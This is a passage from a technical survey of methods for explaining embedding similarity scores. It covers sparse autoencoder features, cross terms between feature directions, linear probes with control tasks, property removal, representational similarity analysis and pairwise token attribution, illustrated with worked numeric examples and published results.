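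Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences embedded by E5-large-v2. It represents the 1,024-dimensional embeddings with 12,288 features, at most 32 of which are active for any sentence. Its reconstructions explained 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. To name each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini the sentences that activated it most strongly and asked for a specific pattern the sentences shared, or "Unlabelable" if there was none. The labels include "Critical Reception of Media" and "Reference to Number 21". One feature responds to the word "Ajax", whether it refers to a football club, a ship or a Greek hero.

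Reconstructed embeddings can explain most of the variance in the originals and still change the search results. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) tested this on SimLM, a search encoder. With 32 active features per text, the rankings from reconstructed embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the original rankings, yet nDCG@10 on the 2019 web queries fell from 0.714 to 0.589. The correlation covers the whole ranked list, so it can stay high while the top results get worse. Allowing 128 active features raised nDCG@10 to 0.664.

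But the extra features made the dictionary harder to interpret. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini an intruder test, with nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't. The model found the intruder 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% of the time with 128. Random guessing would find it 10% of the time.

They also tested the labels on people. Given the labels and activations for one passage, annotators picked it out of ten passages 94% of the time. In a second task, annotators saw a query, two passages and the labels for all three, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher with over 90% accuracy. The first result shows that the labels convey what a passage is about. The second is harder to interpret because the annotators could also read the passages, so they may have succeeded without the labels.

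### Similarity without a shared feature

The features that both texts activate don't fully explain a similarity score, because pairs of different features can also contribute when their directions are not perpendicular. At most 1,024 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 1,024 dimensions, so a dictionary of 12,288 features must contain such pairs.

Suppose a second text has activations b_1 to b_n. Leaving out the fixed vector m for now, the dot product of the two sums is

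(a_1 d_1 + … + a_n d_n) · (b_1 d_1 + … + b_n d_n) = sum over all i and j of a_i b_j (d_i · d_j)

If the directions have length one, the terms with i = j are the same-feature products a_i b_i. The terms with i ≠ j are cross terms, which are zero only when the two directions are perpendicular or one of the features is inactive. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write the double sum as aᵀGb, where G is the matrix of dot products between all pairs of directions.

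If the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.5, a sentence with only the first feature and a sentence with only the second have a similarity of 0.5, although they share no feature.

Cross terms can also contribute to a score that a shared feature seems to explain fully. Suppose "cat" and "kitten" have directions with a cosine of 0.5, and "window" is perpendicular to both. One sentence activates "cat" and "window", and another activates "kitten" and "window", all with strength 1. The dot product is 1 from "window" plus 0.5 from "cat" and "kitten". Each sentence has length √2, so the cosine is 0.75. The only shared feature, "window", accounts for 0.50 of it, and the cross term between "cat" and "kitten" accounts for the other 0.25.

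Small overlaps between feature directions can add up when many features are active. Shin and Kim found a mean absolute cosine of 0.041 between their feature directions and concluded that the features are structurally independent, but random directions in 1,024 dimensions would average only 0.025. Suppose two sentences each have 32 equally active features, with none shared. If every pair of these 64 directions had a cosine of 0.041, the sentences would have a cosine of 0.58. If a random half of the pairs had a cosine of -0.041 instead, the overlaps would mostly cancel, leaving the sentences with a cosine of around 0.04, positive or negative. The mean absolute cosine is therefore not enough to show whether cross terms matter.

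In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measured how much cross terms, the interactions between features active in the same embedding, contribute to squared length in Pythia-160M. In autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights, the magnitudes of the positive and negative cross terms together amounted to 40–50% of the reconstructions' average squared length. The terms partly cancelled, adding a net 15–25%.

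Those figures don't directly measure the cross terms between two texts. In Costa and Tolooshams's more constrained autoencoders, training made features that often occur together more nearly perpendicular, but overlap across the whole dictionary increased. Features that rarely occur together can therefore keep a large overlap. "Cat" and "kitten" might be such a pair if few sentences use both words, and their overlap would then matter mainly in comparisons between two sentences.

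Cross terms are not necessarily errors. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can give correlated features overlapping directions, so that they reinforce each other. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that features with more similar directions tended to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. But *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two features' directions can be similar whether or not the same inputs activate them. Listing the largest cross terms along with the shared features, as in "cat and kitten: 0.25", would be more accurate. If each text has 32 active features, there are 1,024 pairs to consider, and at most 32 of them pair a feature with itself.

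Another approach is to reduce the overlaps during training. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty on the dot products between directions. The penalty can make the dot products smaller but not all zero.

### What else the list omits

The fixed vector m adds its own terms to the dot product. In an encoder such as E5-large, even random pairs of texts have a high cosine similarity on average. If m lies near the average embedding, it could account for most of a typical score in such an encoder without appearing in any list of features.

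Reconstruction error adds further terms. If r and s are the parts of the two embeddings that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, then

x · y = x̂ · ŷ + x̂ · s + r · ŷ + r · s

where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions. Suppose x and y have length one after centering, and each loses 7.4% of its squared length, as Shin and Kim's figure would imply on average. The last term is then at most 0.074, but each of the two middle terms could be as large as 0.26. Real errors will usually be much smaller than these limits. Still, the limits show why a reconstruction that explains 92.6% of the variance needn't preserve 92.6% of every similarity.

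Two search experiments on MS MARCO allow a rough comparison of these losses. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, used the encoder BGE and added an objective that preserves the scores between queries and documents. Park and colleagues used SimLM. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

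| Encoder | Active features | Original embeddings | Reconstructed embeddings | Same-feature products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 32 | 0.361 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| BGE | 128 | 0.361 | 0.346 | 0.331 |
| SimLM | 32 | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.343 |
| SimLM | 128 | 0.411 | 0.371 | 0.368 |

The drop from the original to the reconstructed embeddings reflects reconstruction error. For BGE, performance drops further when the score uses only same-feature products, omitting the cross terms and the terms from m. For SimLM, the results in the last column match or beat those of the reconstruction. But Park and colleagues adjusted the activations there for text length and gave more weight to rare features, so those products form a new search method and don't explain SimLM's own scores. A list of shared features can therefore rank documents well without fully accounting for the cosine.

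### Deleting and amplifying features

Changing a feature shows whether its direction affects the search results. Shin and Kim searched for "The record for the longest jump was broken during the Olympic trials" and found mostly sentences about jumping. When they set the "Jumping Activities" feature to zero, the top results included records in running and swimming.

Shin and Kim describe such edits as precise, but deleting a feature also removes its cross terms. In the earlier example, deleting "cat" from the first sentence lowers its dot product with the second from 1.5 to 1, although the second sentence doesn't activate "cat". They also appear to compare the original query with an edited reconstruction, so reconstruction error could account for some of the change. The five original results scored between 0.844 and 0.848, so a small error could reorder them. Searching with the unedited reconstruction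 would separate the two effects.

Kang and colleagues amplified features instead. For a query about the main purpose of a university education, they strengthened a feature labeled with words such as "employment" and "salary", which raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Strengthening a "learning" feature raised the number about learning from three to five. In a larger test, they amplified the query's strongest feature in every relevant document and eventually reached a perfect mean reciprocal rank. Because they had to know in advance which documents were relevant, this result shows only that amplifying a feature can raise a document's rank.

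*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai et al., 2026) avoided some of these problems by editing the original document embedding. It removed the part of the embedding that lay in the space spanned by the directions of the features the document shared with a query. This lowered the cosine on all seven datasets, and keeping only that part raised it. For features the query didn't share, removal raised the cosine on average and keeping only their part lowered it. Removing the whole space at once avoids having to divide overlaps among individual features. However, some of the effect is expected, because features active in the query tend to point toward the query.

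To get more specific labels, Cai and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on model-written summaries of documents, statements of their purpose, and questions and answers about them. Small networks then predicted the embeddings of these texts from the document's embedding. For a query about Marx's theory of profit, an ordinary autoencoder gave vague shared labels such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". The new method added "Surplus value and capitalist profit". That feature was active in a predicted embedding but not in the document's own code, so it may describe the document better than the similarity score.

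### Listed features and discovered ones

S3BERT covers only the features its designers listed, and a list that suits one task may not suit another. On STS-B, the similarity of the quantifier blocks correlated at 0.52 with human ratings. On pairs of arguments about controversial topics, the correlation was −0.04. The designers also need a program to score each feature, so they can list only what existing tools can measure. But they know before testing what each block should do, so they can easily recognize a failure.

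A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody would think to list, such as references to the number 21, but its features can be mislabeled. The "Ajax" feature could easily be labeled as a football feature if its strongest examples were all about football. Deleting the feature wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the search results would change in the same way under either label. Labels also greatly affect how well features can be used to steer a language model's output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that a new labeling method made autoencoder features about as good at this as LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, after earlier labels had performed far worse.

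The features also depend on the training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M from different random starts and found that their matched features became less similar as the dictionaries grew. Park and colleagues also expect their features to be incomplete and to depend on the dataset.

A list of shared features also leaves out the features that only one text activates, which are needed to explain why two texts differ. For the two sentences about cheese, the list may include cheese and liking, but it would omit negation because that feature would be active in only one sentence. Pairs that differ by a single word such as "not" would also test the labels, since a feature named "negation" should change in nearly all of them and stay the same when the topic changes.

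## Linear probes, ablation and other ways to examine an embedding

An embedding can encode a property that has little effect on cosine similarity, such as negation in S3BERT. Multiplying coordinates shows what each dimension adds to a score. Other methods answer different questions. A linear probe tests whether a simple model can predict a property from the embedding. Ablation tests what changes when a dimension is removed. Representational similarity analysis tests whether two systems rank pairs of items by similarity in the same way. Attribution for paired encoders estimates which pairs of words or image regions produced the score.

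### A readable dimension and a dominant one

Suppose an encoder produces embeddings of length one with 768 dimensions, and one dimension encodes only whether a text is a question, with a value of 0.05 for questions and −0.05 for other texts. A probe can classify every text correctly from the sign of that coordinate. But the dimension adds only 0.0025 to the cosine of two texts of the same kind, and subtracts 0.0025 if only one is a question, so it would almost never appear in a list of the largest products.

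The value 0.05 is above the root mean square coordinate of such an embedding, 0.036, so it isn't unusually small. An ordinary dimension adds little to a sum of 768 products, but a probe can put all its weight on one coordinate. Deleting the dimension and rescaling would change no cosine by more than 0.005, which could only reorder pairs with nearly equal cosines. A later layer of the model might still amplify the dimension and depend on it heavily.

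The reverse happens with a constant dimension. If its value is 0.9 for every text, it adds 0.81 to every cosine and is the largest product in every list, but a probe trained on this dimension alone can do no better than always predicting the most common answer.

### Linear probes and control tasks

To use a linear probe, a researcher collects embeddings with known labels, finds a weighted sum of the coordinates that predicts each label well, and measures accuracy on new items. Rotating the axes doesn't change the accuracy, because the weights can rotate with them.

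A probe may reach high accuracy by memorizing. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that recognizes words can do well even if the embedding holds no separate information about grammar. To measure this ability to memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

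They tested embeddings from ELMo, an early language model, on news text labeled using a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. The nonlinear probes have one hidden layer. The table gives percentages.

| Embedding | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
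| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one, so its higher accuracy on the real task is poor evidence that the embedding contains extra grammatical information. The usual remedy is a simpler probe. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy very little, and training on fewer sentences also helped. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training and was the most popular safeguard at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

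Selectivity is less suitable for comparing embeddings. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the embeddings came from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the embedding as well as the probe. Layer 2 of ELMo has higher selectivity than layer 1 mainly because words are harder to identify from its embeddings, although its accuracy on real tags is slightly lower. Hewitt and Liang take the higher selectivity as a reason to doubt that layer 1 represents parts of speech better, but it doesn't establish that layer 2 does.

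Low selectivity doesn't show that a property is absent either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the property or on something else.

### Probes that see only a few dimensions

An ordinary probe shows that a property is present but not how many dimensions hold it. Testing every subset of 768 dimensions is impossible. Even a search that adds the best remaining dimension at each step, up to 50, would mean training about 38,000 probes for each property.

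In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the embeddings for each value of a property, such as past and present tense. Each distribution has a mean for each dimension and a covariance for each pair of dimensions. They could restrict the probe to a few dimensions without retraining it by keeping only the means and covariances for those dimensions. They then added dimensions one at a time, choosing whichever most improved predictions on separate data.

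They applied this to grammatical properties in 36 languages. The last layer of multilingual BERT needed about 35 of its 768 dimensions to encode a typical property, while fastText, whose word vectors don't vary with context, needed about 10. Two fastText dimensions gave about twice as much information as two BERT dimensions, but the difference nearly disappeared with 50 dimensions. They measured information because accuracy can mislead. Their probe was just over 65% accurate for Latin, but guessing the most common value would have been as accurate.

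Real embeddings don't follow bell curves exactly, so the probe can miss information and its estimates are lower bounds. An older alternative ranks dimensions by their weights in a linear probe, but this is unreliable when dimensions are correlated. If two dimensions are identical, the probe can divide the weight between them in any proportion. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) instead treats the choice of dimensions as unknown and fits it along with the probe. It found that the most informative dimensions overlapped strongly across languages, especially for number and gender.

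The number of dimensions the method needs depends on the choice of axes. If a linear probe can separate two values of a property, rotating the embedding so that one axis lies along the probe's direction lets that single dimension separate them too. The method needs thirty-five of BERT's stored dimensions, but this count is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the property is. Repeating the selection after random rotations would show whether the stored axes concentrate the information.

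### Removing a property from a running model

The earlier ablations of language models and masks on search queries removed chosen coordinates. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers often remove the direction that a probe found. If h is the embedding and w is that direction, scaled to length one, the edited embedding is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

To test whether a model needs a property, researchers try to remove it from the embedding, run the rest of the model on the result, h′, and measure how much performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither a large drop nor the absence of one establishes whether the model needs the property, because the property is usually still in h′.

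Jiang trained small networks to track a running state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s or how deeply its brackets are nested. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, the deletion still reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third.

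Suppose a property y is either 1 or −1 and a two-dimensional embedding stores it twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. Although y is still available, the model's performance collapses if its next step used the first coordinate and survives if that step used the second.

The standard remedy is to repeat the removal. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) trains a probe, removes its direction, and trains another on what remains, until no linear probe can predict the property. It then measures the model's behavior. Jiang adds a comparison with random sets of directions of the same size, because deleting many directions can harm the model regardless of what they encode. In two pretrained models, removing the property this way reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89%, while the random deletions reduced it by less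 than 3%.

The random comparison also helps when a deletion does little harm. Grzywaczewski and colleagues removed 185 low-variance directions from an image-text model, SigLIP2 ViT-B/16, and its accuracy stayed at 88.0%. Removing 185 random directions lowered it to 85.2%. Without this comparison, a small loss is weak evidence that the deleted directions matter less than others, since Takeshita and colleagues found that text encoders often lose little performance when a random half of their dimensions is removed.

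Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, show that repeated removal also makes random changes to the embeddings, and they recommend two more targeted methods. Mean projection deletes the direction between the average embeddings of the two groups. In the example, that direction is (1, 1), so one deletion removes both copies. LEACE is designed to make the smallest change that stops every linear probe from doing better than a constant guess. A nonlinear probe might still recover the property after any of these procedures.

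Jiang also warns against drawing conclusions from removing a direction along which the embedding varies little. The test requires the embedding's squared size along the direction to be at least three times that along a typical random direction. The question dimension would fail this test, since its squared value is 0.0025 and the average over random directions is 0.0013. A real example is Mamba, a pretrained language model, on the odd-or-even task. Removing its probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but removing the whole property eliminated nearly all of the accuracy.

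### Comparing two systems' similarities

Representational similarity analysis computes the similarity of every pair of items in each of two systems, then correlates the two lists of similarities. The systems can have different numbers of dimensions, or no known dimensions, so the method can compare a network with people or with brain recordings. Rotating the embeddings does not change the result if the similarities are dot products or cosines, but it can change the result slightly if they are Pearson correlations, which first subtract the average of each embedding's coordinates.

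Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, collected similarity ratings for six sets of 120 photographs. Ten people rated each of the 7,140 pairs in a set from 0 to 10. The researchers then standardized each dimension of the photographs' 4,096-dimensional embeddings from the image classifier VGG and compared the embeddings' dot products with the average ratings.

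They then gave each dimension's product its own weight:

s_ij = w_1 f_i1 f_j1 + w_2 f_i2 f_j2 + … + w_d f_id f_jd

Here f_ik is image i's coordinate on dimension k, and s_ij is the predicted similarity of images i and j. If every weight is 1, s_ij is the ordinary dot product. The researchers found the weights by linear regression, with the products as predictors and the human ratings as the target, and penalized large weights to limit overfitting.

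The table shows the share of variance in the ratings that each version explained. The test pairs could include images from the training pairs in the "new pairs" column, but not in the "new images" column.

| Photographs | Reliability of ratings | Unweighted | Weighted, new images | Weighted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
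| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Weighting helped in every set, but the results for new images are more trustworthy. Each image occurs in 119 pairs, so fitting the regression to some of an image's pairs can improve its predictions for the others. For furniture, testing only on new images cut the explained variance almost in half.

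The weights also transferred badly between categories. Weights fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variance in the animal ratings, compared with 58% without weights. Fitting all six sets together raised the explained variance from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues report similar results when they left one set out of the fitting. I would treat these results with caution, because the figure listed for fruits is 0.63, which is above the reliability of the fruit ratings. The scores may describe the five sets used for fitting instead of the one left out.

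A large weight means that a dimension's product helps predict human ratings, but the dimension may still contribute little to the network's own similarities. When dimensions are correlated, the weights can also shift between them. Weighting the products makes the result depend on the choice of axes again, because a rotation changes the products. *Human alignment of neural network representations* avoids this by fitting a full linear transformation, which can mix dimensions, to people's odd-one-out choices. The transformation also improved agreement with two datasets in which other people had arranged images on a screen by similarity.

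Without weights, the analysis mostly reflects whatever varies most. If the other dimensions in the question example have no special structure, the cosines with and without the question dimension correlate at 0.998, so removing that dimension would barely change the result. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a case in which two small networks that both computed whether certain sums were odd or even looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features.

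Fitted weights can correct for this, but a better fit doesn't necessarily identify a better model. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) simulated brain responses from a known model, then tried to identify that model from the responses. Reweighting generally improved the fit of both the correct model and a competing model, but it didn't consistently make choosing between them easier.

With little data, reweighting can make the match worse. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) reduced the features of vision models to 40 principal components and fitted nonnegative weights to brain data from about a thousand pairs of scenes. Across 16 sets of features, the average correlation with held-out brain data fell from 0.175 to 0.092. The features' correlation with people's ratings of the scenes fell from 0.60 to 0.15. Testing on new items and on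 a task not used in the fitting guards against mistaking a flexible fit for a real resemblance.

### Attributing a score to pairs of words

None of these methods shows which parts of two inputs made them similar. For a model with a single input, attribution methods give each word a score for its effect on the output. With two inputs, a word's effect depends on the words in the other text, so the scores naturally form a table with a value for every pair of words across the two texts.

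*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) describes a way to divide each embedding coordinate into one part per input token. The method starts from an uninformative input, such as a row of padding tokens, and moves in small steps to the real text, measuring at each step how sensitive every coordinate is to every token. It then averages these sensitivities over the path and multiplies them by how far each token's input moved.

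If u_k(i) is token i's part of coordinate k in the first text, and v_k(j) is token j's part in the second, the similarity is

u · v = sum over all i, j and k of u_k(i) v_k(j)

Each dimension's product in the cosine similarity sum can be divided further into one term per token pair. Adding a dimension's terms over all token pairs gives its product, and adding a token pair's terms over all dimensions gives that pair's attribution.

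For example, suppose "cold tea" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), where "tea" supplies (0.8, 0) and "cold" supplies (0, 0.6). "Hot tea" has the embedding (0.8, −0.6), with "hot" supplying (0, −0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.28. The pair "tea" and "tea" adds 0.64, "cold" and "hot" subtract 0.36, and the other two pairs add nothing. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the dimensions' products from 0.64 and −0.36 to 0.14 and 0.14, but the word pairs' contributions stay the same.

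Möller and colleagues found that, across 1,000 sentence pairs, the 5% of token pairs with the largest attributions added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. They had to include at least 78% of the token pairs to bring that deviation below 5 points. A picture that highlights a few strong matches can therefore badly misrepresent an individual score.

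The attributions sum exactly to the score only if the starting input has an embedding of zero, so the researchers shifted the embeddings, replaced cosine with the dot product, and fine-tuned the model. The best modified encoder's correlation with human ratings was 0.859, compared with 0.876 for the ordinary version. The attributions therefore describe a slightly different model from the one people use. Summing over steps also adds numerical error. For one encoder, 50 steps were enough at layer 9, but attributions to the earliest layers had not converged after 2,500.

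A later version works on unmodified models and gives up the exact total. Opitz and colleagues report that its results correlate well enough with the exact ones. If f is the similarity score and r and s are the uninformative inputs, the attributions for a and b add up to

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s)

The attributions roughly add up to the score only if the last three terms are near zero or cancel out. They may not in an encoder like E5-large, where even unrelated texts score about 0.7. If two texts score 0.8, each scores 0.7 with the same padding text, and the padding text scores 1 with itself, the attributions add up to only 0.4. Reporting the three terms separately would show how much of the score the attributions leave out.

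In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) applied this version to CLIP. For about 3,500 captioned photographs, they selected a word for an object and checked whether the image patch with the highest attribution lay inside a hand-drawn box around that object. It did in 79.0% of cases, compared with 54.6% for a simpler gradient method and 38.1% for multiplying the hidden embeddings of words and patches. When a photograph contained two named objects, the word for one had a negative attribution to the other in 65.6% of cases, so mismatches can lower the similarity score.

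CLIP may recognize an object from its surroundings, so agreement with the boxes people drew around objects doesn't prove that an attribution is faithful. About half of the clear failures were in places such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together. Deleting image patches is a more direct test, and the score fell faster when Moeller and colleagues deleted the patches with the highest attributions than when they deleted random ones. Because deletion creates unnatural images, they also replaced one object in each of 100 captions with a plausible wrong one. The word's attribution to the original object's region fell in 95.2% of cases, as did the overall similarity.

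The location of each attribution is also uncertain. To save computation, the attributions were assigned to a late layer of each encoder, where a patch's embedding already contains information from the rest of the image.

### Requirements of each method

The table assumes that someone already has the embeddings. "Model access" means being able to run the model's later layers or calculate its gradients.

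| Method | Other data | Model access | Training | Depends on axes | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products per dimension | None | No | None | Yes | Contribution to similarity |
| Linear probe | Property labels | No | Probe only | No | Presence |
| Probe on a few dimensions | Property labels | No | Probe only | Yes | Presence in those dimensions |
| Deleting coordinates | A task or score to measure | Only to test later layers | None | Yes | Use by the model or score |
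| Removing a property | Property labels and a task | Yes | Usually repeated probes | No | Use by the model |
| Similarity analysis | Another system's similarities | No | None | No, with cosines | Overall agreement between systems |
| Similarity analysis with weighted products | Human or brain similarities | No | Weights only | Yes | Presence of information that predicts those similarities |
| Attribution to input pairs | An uninformative input | Yes | None, or fine-tuning for exact totals | No | Contribution of input parts to similarity |

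A linear probe can also supply an axis for the product reading. If w is the probe's direction scaled to length one, it contributes (u · w)(v · w) to the cosine of two unit-length embeddings u and v. This product doesn't depend on the stored axes. In the question example, it is again 0.0025 or −0.0025. If the property lies along several directions, as in Jiang's experiments, the products along perpendicular directions that span them all describe its contribution more fully.
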